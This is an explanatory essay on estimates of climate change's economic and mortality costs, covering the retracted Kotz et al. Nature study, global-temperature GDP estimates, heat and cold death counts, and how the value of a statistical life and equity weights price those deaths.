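In April 2024 *Nature* published *The economic commitment of climate change*, by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. They projected that within 26 years average income would be 19 percent lower (range 11 to 29 percent) than without climate change, whatever people did about emissions in the meantime. They put the damage at $38 trillion a year by 2049.

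Few papers in the field have been as influential as this one. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used the paper's estimates in the latest version of the scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate risk, according to Schneider's *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*.

Retraction Watch (2025), a website that follows withdrawn research, reported that *Nature* published two critiques of the paper in August 2025. In one, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who co-wrote the 2015 study, found that the paper implied a 62 percent loss of world output by 2100, about three times earlier estimates. They traced the excess to anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. When they removed that country, the result was similar to earlier estimates.

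One country can matter this much because a regression gives extra weight to extreme values. If a region's recorded output collapses in an unusually warm year, the regression attributes some of the collapse to the heat, even if the cause was a war, a currency reform or a typing error. Such errors are not rare. An early version of one dataset of regional output showed production per person in Madrid falling by almost 90 percent between 1994 and 1995, but a later version shows it rising by 5 percent.

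In the second critique, Christof Schötz of the Technical University of Munich and the Potsdam Institute objected to how the study treated spatial correlation, the tendency of neighbouring places to have good and bad years together. If a recession hits forty regions of a country at once, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to forty, and counting them as forty makes the range of error too narrow. Schötz argued that with a proper correction the results were no longer statistically significant, meaning that the data could not rule out an effect of zero.

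Kotz, Levermann and Wenz broadly agreed with both critiques. After they corrected the data and changed the method, their estimated loss by mid-century was 17 percent, with a range of 6 to 31 percent. Because both changed, the small move from 19 to 17 percent is not evidence that the Uzbek figures had little effect. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the three retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They took full responsibility and planned to submit a new version, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). They still find that the damage to mid-century exceeds the cost of cutting emissions.

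Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not solved the problem he raised. It allowed for correlation between nearby regions, but he thinks many regions' economies move together because they belong to the same economic zone. The three replied that the correlations faded with distance. Schötz's later work with two colleagues gives his view some support at the level of whole countries. They found an average correlation in growth of 0.36 between European Union members that do not border each other, and of only 0.15 between neighbouring countries worldwide.

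*Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, 2026) estimates how growth responds to unexpected weather in 1,659 regions. Most projections add the same warming to every day of the year, although summers in much of the northern hemisphere are warming faster than the annual average. Correcting for this raised the estimated loss of annual growth at mid-century by 0.052 percentage points, or about 16 percent, to nearly 0.4 points. If that slowdown lasted for 25 years, it would lower income by about 9 percent.

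### A warmer planet or a warmer country?

Year effects remove whatever affects all countries at once. This is useful when the common shock is a recession, but if a warm year for the whole planet harms every country, year effects remove that harm from the estimate too. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig 2024, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026) therefore measures how output changes when the average temperature of the whole planet, including the oceans, departs from its trend.

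Bilal and Känzig used two datasets, one with 173 countries from 1960 to 2019 and one with 43 countries from 1860 to 2019. They predicted each year's global temperature from earlier years and treated the difference between the actual and predicted temperatures as a shock. These shocks come from natural causes such as El Niño, volcanic eruptions and the solar cycle, and the largest are about 0.3°C. They tracked output over the ten years after a shock, adjusting for recessions, oil prices and interest rates. Scaled up to a 1°C shock, the estimated loss in GDP per person was 14 percent after six years in the shorter dataset and 18 percent after five years in the longer one. The 95 percent ranges are wide, from 6 to 22 percent and from 6 to 30 percent.

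A natural temperature shock fades, though global temperature was still almost half a degree higher several years after a one-degree shock. To estimate the effect of permanent warming, Bilal and Känzig divided the accumulated loss of output by the accumulated warmth. For example, if output were 10 percent lower on average over the decade and the planet half a degree warmer, one degree of permanent warming would lower output by 20 percent. They estimated a loss of 22 percent per degree with the shorter dataset and 34 percent with the longer one. When they applied the same procedure to each country's own temperature, the loss was only 3 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero.

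Bilal and Känzig attribute the difference to extreme weather. Droughts, storms and heavy rain depend more on the heat and moisture of the whole climate system, particularly the oceans, than on one country's temperature. After a global shock, the share of extremely hot days rose about fivefold per degree, and droughts became 15 percent more common. They calculate that four kinds of extreme weather account for about half of the effect on output. They have not identified what causes the other half.

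In the earlier example, a tonne of carbon dioxide cost the world about 75 cents a year under the DICE damage function. At a loss of 22 percent per degree, it would cost about $12 a year. Bilal and Känzig put the social cost of carbon above $1,200 a tonne, with a range of $399 to $2,015. Their model gives $149 when it uses local temperature.

Bilal and Känzig find large losses even though they assume a level effect rather than a growth effect. In their main scenario, warming reaches 3°C in 2100 and GDP per person is 53 percent lower than it would have been without that warming, with a range of 29 to 77 percent. If growth would otherwise have tripled incomes, people in 2100 would still be about 1.4 times as rich as people today in the central case, but at the top of the range they would be poorer. The size of a level effect can therefore matter more than whether warming also slows growth.

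Bilal and Känzig's estimate also implies that world GDP per person would be more than 20 percent higher today if the planet had not warmed since 1960. They argue that nobody noticed this loss because the warming came in small steps, and ordinary ups and downs in the economy hid the effect of each one. That is possible, but it also means the loss is hard to confirm from the historical record.

### Can history settle the question?

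Finbar Curtin and Matthew Burgess of the University of Wyoming argue in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* (2026) that the effect of temperature on income varies too much from place to place and from decade to decade for anyone to estimate it from about 60 years of national accounts. El Salvador and Iraq have the same average temperature, but El Salvador is a tropical service economy and Iraq is a desert oil state, and their output responds differently to heat. Putting both on one curve assumes that they respond alike. Giving each country and each period its own curve would avoid that assumption, but would leave too few data to estimate any of the curves.

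To test the argument, Curtin and Burgess reran three well-known studies. When they dropped six of the more than 6,000 observations that Burke and colleagues used, the estimated effect of temperature on growth shrank by about a quarter, according to Curtin's summary. The influential observations are economic miracles and disasters that happened to fall in unusually hot or cold years. Rwanda's genocide came in a hot year, and Armenia's economy collapsed with the Soviet Union in a cold one. Both events affect the curve used to project how a warmer climate will affect the United States. Pielke, a prominent critic of this literature, writes in his commentary *Cargo Cult Climate Economics* that the effect disappears in data from after 2000.

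Curtin and Burgess question whether Bilal and Känzig can use losses associated with warm years to estimate the damage from climate change. El Niño warms the planet, but it also changes rainfall and winds in ways that greenhouse warming may not. If those changes cause part of the loss, the estimate is a less reliable guide to the effects of climate change. Curtin and Burgess found that the estimate from the shorter dataset, which Bilal and Känzig use for their main projections, is sensitive to the adjustments for El Niño and slow trends. The longer dataset gave more robust results, but it leaves out many of the countries most exposed to the climate.

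Bilal and Känzig had already addressed some of Curtin's criticisms in their own paper. Their estimate hardly changed when they adjusted for an index of El Niño or for volcanic eruptions. It also held up when they removed any single year, and in several shorter periods, including 1980 to 2019, though they acknowledge that results for the shorter periods are stable only with careful adjustment for recessions, oil prices and interest rates.

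The existing data cannot easily settle this argument. Global temperature has only one value a year, so sixty years provide about sixty observations, and the largest natural shock is about a tenth of the warming that the estimate has to cover. Studies of local temperature have thousands of observations but cannot detect harm that reaches every country at once. Curtin and Burgess say that the cost of warming is deeply uncertain and that governments should plan accordingly, but they do not conclude that warming is harmless.

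Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2026), in *Statistical learning for climate-GDP panels*, tested how well the local approach predicts growth. They first removed 3,422 of 15,189 growth figures, including figures from wars, obvious errors and values that statisticians had filled in by formula. In one of their examples, temperature became statistically significant only after this cleaning. They then used several methods to select from 708 climate variables, fitted the models to data from before 2007 and tried to predict growth from 2007 onward.

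Annual average temperature, which most of the literature relies on, had no predictive power. The methods consistently chose only one variable, the square of the previous year's highest humidity. The best model explained 0.19 percent of the variation in growth, and a random guess would have done as well about one time in fifty.

Temperature could be expected to explain little of the variation in growth, because wars, booms and recessions affect growth far more. Once a researcher has removed the country and year effects, a country's temperature typically varies by about half a degree and growth rates by around four percentage points. If each degree took one point off growth everywhere, temperature would explain only about 1.5 percent of the variation. The 0.19 percent found is well below that, which makes a steady slowdown of one point per degree hard to believe. The test does not apply to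 the global effect that Bilal and Känzig estimate, because Schötz and colleagues also use year effects, which remove changes shared by all countries.

They also found that the curved relationship between temperature and growth became much weaker after 1992. People may have adapted as air conditioning spread and workers left farming, which would make projections of damage based on the older data too high. Alternatively, the earlier relationship may have been partly a coincidence of wars and weather, and the projections never had a firm basis.

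## How many people does gradual warming kill?

Temperature explains very little of the variation in economic growth, but its effect on deaths is easier to detect. Countries report their output a few times a year at most, but many register every death with its date and place, so researchers can compare thousands of hot days with thousands of mild ones in the same city. They need these comparisons because doctors rarely write heat or cold on a death certificate. Most people whom temperature kills die of heart attacks, strokes or lung infections that the weather made more likely, and nobody can tell which of these deaths the weather caused.

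### The temperature of least risk

If a researcher plots a city's daily deaths against the day's average temperature, the points usually form a U. Deaths are lowest at a mild temperature and rise as days get hotter or colder. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler, in *How many people does heat actually kill?*, puts this temperature of least risk at around 20°C in most places. Epidemiologists treat the deaths at that temperature as the baseline and attribute any excess on other days to heat or cold:

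deaths from temperature = D · (R − 1) / R

Here D is the number of deaths on a given day, and R is the risk of dying at that day's temperature divided by the lowest risk at any temperature. If 50 people die on a typical day at 20°C, where the risk is lowest, and 75 on a typical day at 30°C, R is 1.5 at 30°C, and the formula attributes 25 of the 75 deaths to heat.

Some people would die from heat even without climate change. To find the deaths that warming adds, a researcher calculates the death toll at today's temperatures, then subtracts the toll for a cooler climate, using today's population and today's curve relating temperature to deaths in both cases. Dessler and a graduate student counted heat deaths in Texas in three ways and got very different numbers.

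| What the method counts | Deaths per year in Texas, 2010–2023 |
|---|---|
| All deaths from heat above the temperature of least risk | about 1,130 |
| Only heat deaths on extremely hot days (the hottest 5 percent) | 248 |
| Extra deaths because the climate is hotter than in 1950–1963 | about 900 |

Headlines usually report the first kind of number. For example, most of the people included in a widely quoted figure of 62,000 heat deaths in Europe died on ordinary warm days, and many of them would have died in a mild summer too. The official Texas count from death certificates is close to the second number in normal years but well below it in very hot ones.

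### Why cold kills more, and why warming can still add deaths

Burkart, Brauer and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the cause-specific relative risks of non-optimal temperature on daily mortality*, matched 64.9 million deaths in nine countries with the local temperature on the day of each death. Cold killed more people than heat in all nine. In China in 2019, cold killed 32 people per 100,000 and heat killed about 3. When they applied their results to the whole world, they attributed 1.69 million deaths in 2019 to heat and cold together. The Breakthrough Institute's *Human Deaths from Hot and Cold Temperatures and Implications for Climate Change* cites another estimate of 5.1 million deaths a year, 4.6 million of them from cold. Burkart and colleagues counted only 17 causes of death that clearly respond to temperature, which probably explains part of the gap.

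Cold kills more people than heat because most cities are usually colder than the temperature at which their death risk is lowest. A day at 12°C is only slightly riskier than a day at 20°C, but a temperate city has hundreds of cool days like that a year.

The largest dataset so far, covering nearly 500 million deaths in 115 countries and territories, broadly confirms this. In *Understanding and Addressing Temperature Impacts on Mortality*, Burke, Wilson and colleagues (2025) find that heat and cold together account for 3 to 15 percent of deaths in these countries. Cold kills more than heat in most of the settings studied, including poorer tropical countries. In an earlier draft with data from only 30 countries, cold killed more in every setting.

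The comparison may also somewhat understate the harm of heat relative to cold. Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told Scientific American, in *U.S. Heat Deaths Will Soar as the Climate Crisis Worsens*, that heat deaths are very likely undercounted relative to cold deaths. Researchers count deaths for three weeks after a cold day but only three days after a hot one. Low temperatures also directly cause only some of winter's extra deaths, as the climate scientists' website RealClimate points out. Milder winters would not prevent the rest, which come from influenza and other seasonal dangers.

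Even if cold kills far more people than heat today, warming can increase total deaths, because one more degree makes each cool day only one degree milder. Suppose that in some city each degree below the temperature of least risk adds one death a day and each degree above it adds four. If the city has 300 cool days and 65 hot ones, a degree of warming prevents 300 cold deaths a year and causes 260 heat deaths, saving 40 lives. Suppose a second city with the same risks has 200 cool days, averaging 5°C below the temperature of least risk, and 165 hot days, averaging 1°C above it. Cold kills 1,000 people a year there and heat kills 660, but a degree of warming prevents only 200 cold deaths and causes 660 more heat deaths, a net increase of 460.

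Burkart and colleagues found that the risk from cold rises gradually over a wide range of temperatures, while the risk from heat is concentrated at the hot end. Each further degree of warming also turns some cool days into hot ones, so temperature-related deaths in a place can fall at first and rise later. Lab Manager describes a study of England and Wales that found a slight fall in these deaths at about 1.2°C of global warming. At 2°C, however, deaths on the ten hottest days of the year would rise from about 117 a day to about 166.

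### From 40 countries to the whole world

In *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (2020, revised 2022), Carleton, Jina and colleagues used death records to estimate a price per tonne of carbon dioxide. They collected yearly death rates for counties or similar districts in 40 countries, which hold 38 percent of the world's population, and separated children under five, people aged 5 to 64 and people over 64. Like the growth studies, theirs is a panel regression, with a constant for each district and another for each country in each year. It tests whether a district had more deaths than usual in a year with more hot or cold days than usual.

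Compared with a day at 20°C, a day at 35°C added about 4.7 deaths per 100,000 people over 64, and a day at −5°C added 3.4. Death rates among younger people changed little on average.

People adapt to the climate they live in, so Carleton and colleagues let the curve vary from place to place:

effect of a day = (γ₀ + γ₁ · average temperature + γ₂ · log income) · T

T is the day's temperature, which enters through several terms so that the curve can bend, and the regression estimates the γ (gamma) values. Hot days were less deadly in hotter or richer places. A day at 30°C raises the death rate of older people about 15 times as much in Seattle as in Houston. The two cities are similarly rich, but Houston has about 26 such days a year and Seattle almost none. At the time of the data, all Houston homes had air conditioning, and 27 percent of Seattle homes did.

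The formula can also produce estimates for countries without usable death records, since it needs only a place's average temperature and income. Carleton and colleagues divided the world's land into 24,378 regions, gave each a curve, and adjusted it year by year to 2100 as projected temperatures and incomes rose. They repeated the calculation with 33 climate projections and many random draws of the γ numbers to reflect the uncertainty in both.

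Under high emissions, warming would add an average of 73 deaths per 100,000 people a year in 2100, close to the present death rate from all infectious diseases combined. If people got no richer and did not adapt, the figure would be 221. Higher incomes reduce it to 104, and adaptation to the hotter climate reduces it to 73. The effect varies widely between places. Accra, Ghana, would have about 100 more days above 32°C each year and 140 more deaths per 100,000 people, an increase of 17 percent over its current death rate. In Berlin, milder winters would prevent about 150 deaths per 100,000 people, or 15 percent of its current death rate.

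| High emissions, 2100 | Change in deaths per 100,000 | Cost of adapting, in equivalent deaths per 100,000 | Deaths and adaptation, valued as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | +73 | 12 | 3.2% |
| Pakistan | +322 | 54 | 27.5% |
| Bangladesh | +214 | 35 | 18.5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | +121 | 11 | 8.4% |
| India | +61 | 2 | 6.0% |
| China | +1 | 18 | 1.9% |
| United States | about 0 | 10 | 1.0% |
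| Europe | −96 | 91 | 0.1% |

The high-emissions scenario leads to about 4.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the Climate Impact Lab, which produced the study. Climate modellers now consider emissions that high implausible. The study's moderate scenario, with about 2.4°C of warming, is much closer to the UN's current projections of 2.6 to 2.8°C. In that scenario, the average is 11 deaths per 100,000 people a year, compared with 73 in the high-emissions scenario. In a world of 9.9 billion people, those rates would mean about 1.1 million and 7 million deaths a year.

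The ranges around both averages are wide. Under moderate emissions, the middle 80 percent of results run from 36 fewer deaths per 100,000 to 62 more, so a net saving of lives is possible. Under high emissions, they run from 22 fewer to 197 more. The median under high emissions is 42 more deaths per 100,000, well below the average of 73, because a minority of very bad outcomes pulls the average up.

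The estimated benefit of higher income is large but uncertain. It accounts for most of the fall from 221 to 73, but for people over 64, who suffer most of the harm, the estimated effect of income is not statistically significant. Carleton and colleagues also had to infer the benefit by comparing richer places with poorer ones, which differ in many other ways. Burke and colleagues, who studied many more countries, found that higher income within a country does not consistently make people less vulnerable to heat and cold. If income protects people less than the projection assumes, the toll under high emissions would be well above 73, and the case that getting richer is the best protection would be weaker.

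### What adaptation costs

Air conditioners, insulated houses and cancelled afternoons outdoors all cost something, but nobody has a list of everything people do to protect themselves, so Carleton and colleagues infer the cost from behaviour. They assume that people keep adding protection until the next bit costs as much as the added safety is worth to them. They use a regression to estimate how much safer people become when their climate warms slightly, and the value of that extra safety gives the cost of the last bit of protection. Adding up these costs over many small steps of warming gives the total.

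On average, adaptation prevents 31 deaths per 100,000 in 2100 under high emissions and costs as much as people would pay to avoid about 12 deaths per 100,000. The benefit exceeds the cost because protection that is barely worth buying after one degree of warming is worth much more than its price after three. The method assumes that people can buy any protection that is worth its price. If a family in Lahore would buy an air conditioner but can't borrow the money, the method would overstate the cost of protection.

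Carleton and colleagues combined deaths and adaptation costs using the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. The total loss is 3.2 percent of world output in 2100 under high emissions and 0.6 percent under moderate emissions. Under high emissions, the middle half of the estimates runs from a gain of 5.4 percent to a loss of 9.1 percent.

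Each additional tonne of carbon dioxide causes an estimated $36.6 of harm through temperature-related deaths and the cost of avoiding them, assuming high emissions and a 2 percent discount rate. The middle range is −$7.8 to $73, and about two-thirds of the harm occurs after 2100. The estimate falls to $14.2 with a 3 percent discount rate, or to $17.1 with moderate emissions and a 2 percent rate. The estimate from the GIVE model, which uses other mortality studies, is $90 a tonne for deaths, while the estimate from the older FUND model was less than $2 for comparable health effects.

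### The tolls of 2023 and of the current El Niño

The Lancet Countdown, an international research project that tracks climate and health, estimates in *1.1.5 Heat-related mortality* (2026) that heat killed a record 710,000 people in 2023. It attributes 71.5 percent of those deaths, or about 508,000, to climate change. To calculate that share, the researchers reran their model with the temperatures the world would have had without human-caused warming. The model is based on death records from 129 countries. Average yearly heat deaths were nearly 36 percent higher in 2016–23 than in 2006–15, according to EconoTimes' *Lancet Estimates Heat Was Linked to 710,000 Deaths Worldwide in 2023* (2026).

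The 508,000 leaves out the people whom milder winters saved, so it is not the net effect of warming on deaths. The 710,000 includes deaths on moderately warm days as well as in heatwaves. *Global excess deaths associated with heatwaves in 2023* (Hundessa, Huang and Xu, 2025) counts only deaths in heatwaves and puts them at about 178,000 for the same year. The 710,000 is about four times that, roughly the same ratio as between the first two counts in Texas.

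The strong El Niño of 2026–27 shows what a sudden jump in temperature might do. The Climate Impact Lab's *451,000 at Risk* (2026) applies the curves of Carleton and colleagues to seasonal weather forecasts and projects 451,000 more heat deaths from June 2026 to February 2027 than in a normal year. Land temperatures would be about 1.2°C above normal, a level the researchers expect to be ordinary in about twenty years. From September to February, they project 31,400 extra deaths in Nigeria, 19,300 in Indonesia and 17,500 in Sudan.

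These deaths come on top of the long-term trend. The warmth also arrives too fast for people to adapt, so the same temperatures should kill fewer people once they are normal. The projection is most alarming in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, but it is hard to check there because few deaths enter official records.

Averages over many years can also hide the deaths from a single week of extreme heat. *Increasing risk of mass human heat mortality if historical weather patterns recur* (2025, in the journal *Nature Climate Change*) models five past European heatwaves in a warmer climate. It estimates that the weather of August 2003 would kill 17,800 people across Europe in one week at 1.5°C of global warming, and 32,000 at 3°C.

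All these studies relate deaths to local temperature. Carleton and colleagues' regression also includes a constant for each country and year, so it misses any harm that hits a whole country at once, such as a rise in food prices after droughts abroad. *Global Temperature and Global Mortality*, by Bilal, Känzig and Lisiecki (September 2026), instead uses the temperature of the whole planet. The same change had made Bilal and Känzig's estimate of lost output about seven times larger. The increase for deaths could be smaller, since a hot day strains the heart regardless of temperatures elsewhere. The approach also has the same shortage of yearly observations.

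### What the counts leave out

Curves of deaths against temperature include only deaths within days or weeks of hot or cold weather, or within the same year in the study by Carleton and colleagues. They mostly leave out deaths from failed harvests, floods, malaria spreading to new areas, wars over water, and wildfire smoke. The Lancet Countdown tracks hunger, infectious disease, drought and wildfires, but does not add them to its count of heat deaths.

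Estimates that include such causes are old and rough. The journalist Zoya Teirstein recounts how the Australian epidemiologist Anthony McMichael and his team attributed 166,000 deaths in 2000 to climate change. Their total covered diarrhoea, malnutrition, malaria, flooding and heart disease, with heart disease as a stand-in for heat. Poverty strongly affects how many people die of hunger, malaria and diarrhoea, so these deaths could become rarer as countries grow richer, even if warming makes each danger worse.

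The climate scientist Drew Shindell calculated that burning enough extra fossil fuel to go from 1.5°C to 2°C of warming would also produce air pollution that kills 153 million people early, according to The New York Times' *Just How Many People Will Die From Climate Change*. These deaths are a strong reason to burn less fuel, but counting them as climate deaths overstates the harm from warming, because the pollution comes from burning the fuel. Wildfire smoke is different, because warming makes some fires worse.

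Claims that warming will kill billions depend on food supplies or societies collapsing, and the relationship between temperature and death rates can't show whether that will happen. The researcher Daniel Bressler's widely quoted projection of 83 million extra deaths by 2100 includes only deaths caused by temperature.

Even for temperature alone, the estimates could be wrong in either direction. The poorest places have the least data. None of the 40 countries in Carleton and colleagues' main dataset is in sub-Saharan Africa, so the projection for Accra comes from patterns in places such as Brazil, Mexico and Europe. When the researchers tested their model on India, which they had left out of the main data, it underestimated the harm. Their curves imply that a day at 35°C kills about 50 percent more older people in the countries without data than in those with it. *Global heat mortality data*,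 from SEforALL, an international organisation that promotes access to energy, reports projections of more than 60 extra deaths per 100,000 by 2050 in parts of the Sahel and notes that missing records may hide a larger toll.

Humidity adds further uncertainty. Sweat cools people less in damp air, but Carleton and colleagues had no detailed historical records of humidity and left it out.

Other gaps would make the estimates too high. The Lancet Countdown assumes its curves linking temperature to deaths do not change over time, and it warns that this may overstate heat deaths if people have adapted. Carleton and colleagues ignore migration, though someone who leaves a dangerously hot region may survive. They also leave out the chance that inventors will make cooling much cheaper as demand grows.

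### Deaths and years of life

A death toll counts a frail 85-year-old who dies in a cold January the same as a three-year-old who dies in a heatwave. Epidemiologists therefore also count life-years lost, the years that the dead would otherwise have lived. Suppose that milder winters save 1,000 people of about 80, who each live another nine years, while hotter summers kill 200 small children who would each have lived another 65. Deaths fall by 800, but there is a net loss of 4,000 life-years, because 9,000 are gained and 13,000 are lost.

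Comparing the number of heat deaths with the number of cold deaths makes warming look less harmful than comparing the years of life lost, because heat and cold kill different people. Burke and colleagues found that the temperature of least risk rises with age, so younger people are generally more vulnerable to heat and older people to cold. The cause of death matters too. *Mortality risk due to non-optimum temperatures by cause of death* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,117 places, and Monash University's *Study of more than 46m deaths globally* (2026) reports that heat caused most of the temperature-related deaths from infections and injuries. Burkart and colleagues found that murders, suicides and drownings increase steadily with temperature, and many of their victims are young.

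Counting life-years instead of deaths can also make the toll smaller. Some people who die in a heatwave were so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway, and estimates based on daily records count those deaths in full. Carleton and colleagues use yearly death rates, so a death that heat brings forward from September to July does not add to their total. Heat may still be more likely to kill the frailest people in each age group, in which case using the average life expectancy for their age would overstate the life-years lost.

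Carleton and colleagues value each death by the years of life lost. When they value all deaths equally instead, the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide under high emissions rises from $36.6 to $65.1, because so many of the extra deaths are among people over 64. Under moderate emissions it falls slightly, from $17.1 to $14.9. With the cost of adaptation included, Europe gains slightly from warming when the effect is measured in deaths, because milder winters save so many older people, but loses slightly when it is measured in money, because each older person's death is valued at fewer dollars.

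## How is a death weighed against lost income?

Any model that adds deaths to lost income must put a price on the deaths, and economists often infer that price from wages. The prices that Carleton and colleagues used turned Europe's slight gain from warming into a slight loss.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 roofers each earn $1,000 a year more than they would in a warehouse, but each has an extra one in 10,000 chance of dying at work that year. On average, the extra risk kills one of them a year, and together they earn an extra $10 million for accepting it. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life, and they estimate it by comparing wages in dangerous and safe jobs, after allowing for differences in skill and working conditions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used an average of about $10 million for Americans, according to *Breaking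 Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2025).

The figure describes how people treat small risks, and few would accept $10 million for certain death. It is also imprecise, because workers often misjudge their risks, dangerous jobs tend to attract the people who mind danger least, and people with no better offer accept little extra pay for the danger. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, cite estimates from about $2 million to $9 million.

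Analysts can also put a price on each year of life, usually by dividing the value of a statistical life by the years a person has left. If that value is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000. At that rate, the death of a child with 65 years left counts as about $16 million, and that of an 80-year-old with nine years left as $2.25 million. This method fits the view that death is bad because of the life it takes away, while the view that age gives nobody a weaker claim to protection supports counting all deaths equally.

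### Why a year of life gains value as people get richer

The welfare formula for consumption can also give a price for a year of life. If a year brings welfare u(c), and one more dollar adds u′(c), the year is worth u(c)/u′(c) dollars. But when η is above 1, the usual formula gives negative welfare at every level of consumption. If death counts as zero, everybody would then be better off dead. Hall and Jones therefore add a constant, b:

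u(c) = b + c^(1−η) / (1−η)

value of a year = u(c) / u′(c) = b · c^η − c / (η−1)

The constant affects only how people trade money against time alive, not how they divide their money between goods such as cars and clothes. Economists choose it so that the formula matches an observed value of life. The table assumes an American who consumes $50,000 a year and values a year of life at $250,000.

| η | Value of a year at $50,000 | Value of a year at $100,000 | Consumption at which the value reaches zero |
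|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 1 | $250,000 | $569,000 | $337 |
| 2 | $250,000 | $1,100,000 | $8,333 |

At η = 2, doubling consumption makes a year of life 4.4 times as valuable. A rich person gains little from a third car but much more from another year of living well. Hall and Jones use this to explain why the share of resources Americans spent on health rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. They calculate that the best share would probably exceed 30 percent by the middle of this century.

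Direct evidence on how the value of life changes with income is mixed. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2013) cites a comparison across many studies in which the value rises more slowly than income, and two studies of changes over time in which it rises about twice as fast as income.

The last column of the table shows a flaw in the formula. At η = 2, it implies that anyone who consumes less than $8,333 a year would be better off dead, yet billions of people live on less and want to go on living. Jones sets the problem aside because he considers the threshold very low for plausible numbers. That may be reasonable for a model of the United States, but most of the deaths in climate models happen in poor countries. Climate modellers therefore usually start from an American value and scale it by income.

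### Should a rich society stop taking risks?

Jones asks what these values imply for economic growth. In his simplest model, which he compares to Russian roulette, each generation decides whether to do research. Research normally raises consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the generation. Global warming is among his examples of technological dangers. Research is worth the risk as long as:

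g > π/(1−π) · u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

The last term is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, which is 5 for the American consuming $50,000. Suppose research raises consumption by 2 percent and carries a 0.2 percent risk of disaster. The right side is then about 0.01, less than the gain of 0.02, so the gamble is worth taking. At η = 2 and a consumption of $100,000, the ratio is 11 and the right side is 0.022, so the same gamble is no longer worth taking. People should stop taking it when consumption reaches about $90,000. At η = 1 they should stop only at about $6.6 million, and at η = 0.8 they should never stop.

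The roulette model leaves out research that makes life safer, such as new vaccines. Jones's fuller model divides scientists and workers between consumption goods and life-saving goods. As a society gets safer, it has fewer deaths left to prevent, but as it gets richer, preventing each one is worth more. If that value rises fast enough to outweigh the fall in deaths, scientists and workers should keep moving into life-saving goods, and growth in consumption might slow from 4 percent a year to 1 percent without ever stopping. GDP would still grow at its usual rate in the long run, because it includes life-saving goods.

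Jones concludes from studies of health spending and death rates that safety wins this race if η is above roughly 1.3. He also finds that health's share of American research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007, as his theory predicts, though he accepts that other causes could explain the rise.

The argument weakens the idea that deaths from warming will matter little because people will be richer. If consumption triples and η = 2, a year of life becomes worth about ten times as many dollars, although the same η also reduces the weight of each future dollar. The argument does not show that cutting emissions is the best way to spend money on safety, since clinics also save lives. The roulette model also assumes that the people who take the risk get the reward, but the people who gain most from burning fuel are mostly not the ones heat will kill.

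### A death in a rich country and a death in a poor one

Richer people pay more for safety, and the standard assumption is that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income. If the value is $10 million in the United States at an income of $80,000, or 125 times income, it is $312,500 in a country with an income of $2,500. One American death then counts as much as 32 deaths there.

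Equity weights correct for the different value of a dollar to rich and poor people. Each loss is multiplied by:

weight = (reference income / income of the person who loses)^η

With the world average of $13,500 as the reference income and η = 1, a poor person's dollar is multiplied by 5.4 and an American's by about 0.17, which gives the two deaths the same value.

| | United States | Poor country |
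|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $80,000 | $2,500 |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $312,500 |
| Value after weighting, η = 1 | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| Value after weighting, η = 1.4 | $0.8 million | $3.3 million |

At η = 1, the two deaths count equally because the weight falls with income exactly as fast as the value of a statistical life rises. At η = 1.4, the weight falls faster, so the poor person's death counts four times as much as the American's. Bressler's reason for weighting is that poor people pay less for safety because they need each dollar more, not because they value their lives less.

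Valuing deaths in poor countries below deaths in rich ones caused a public dispute in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, was finishing its second major report. The economists who wrote its chapter on damages, led by David Pearce of University College London, relied on studies that valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and a death in a poor country at a tenth of that or less. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London campaign group, led the protests, and India and other developing countries objected. The chapter kept its figures, but the summary that governments approved treated them with much more caution. In 1997 three of the chapter's authors, Samuel Fankhauser, Richard Tol and Pearce, proposed equity weights as a correction, but noted that many reasonable welfare functions still give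 unequal values.

Unequal values make the most sense when the same people pay for safety and benefit from it. At the values in the table, a person with an income of $2,500 would give up about $31 a year to cut their risk of death by one in 10,000. A government that valued the same cut at $1.7 million per death would be willing to spend $169 per person, or nearly 7 percent of income. If it raised that money from the same people, it would take money they would rather spend on food or school.

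Emission cuts are different because rich countries would pay for many of them, while most of the lives saved would be in poor countries. If a model values deaths in poorer countries less, moving a death from Ireland to Niger reduces the measured harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Defenders of these unequal values appeal to the standard cost-benefit test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. Bressler points out that most climate models apply this test incorrectly because they adjust incomes for local prices, so their dollars are not money that one country could send to another.

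British and American agencies have long used one average value for the deaths of all their own citizens, rich or poor. But in 2023 the EPA valued deaths abroad in proportion to each country's income, and it has since stopped putting a money value on some health benefits. Using one value for all deaths is not fully consistent either, unless other losses are weighted by income. Without that weighting, a death in Niger counts as much as a death in Ireland, but so does a dollar of lost harvest, even though losing it hurts a farmer in Niger far more.

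### Adding deaths to DICE

Early versions of DICE included hardly any deaths. In *The mortality cost of carbon*, Bressler (2021) examined the studies behind the 2016 version and concluded that deaths made up less than 5 percent of its damages. He therefore added a second curve that relates warming to the world's death rate. He reviewed 100 studies and kept the three that came closest to covering the world: a World Health Organization report, a 2017 study by epidemiologists and an early version of the work by Carleton and colleagues.

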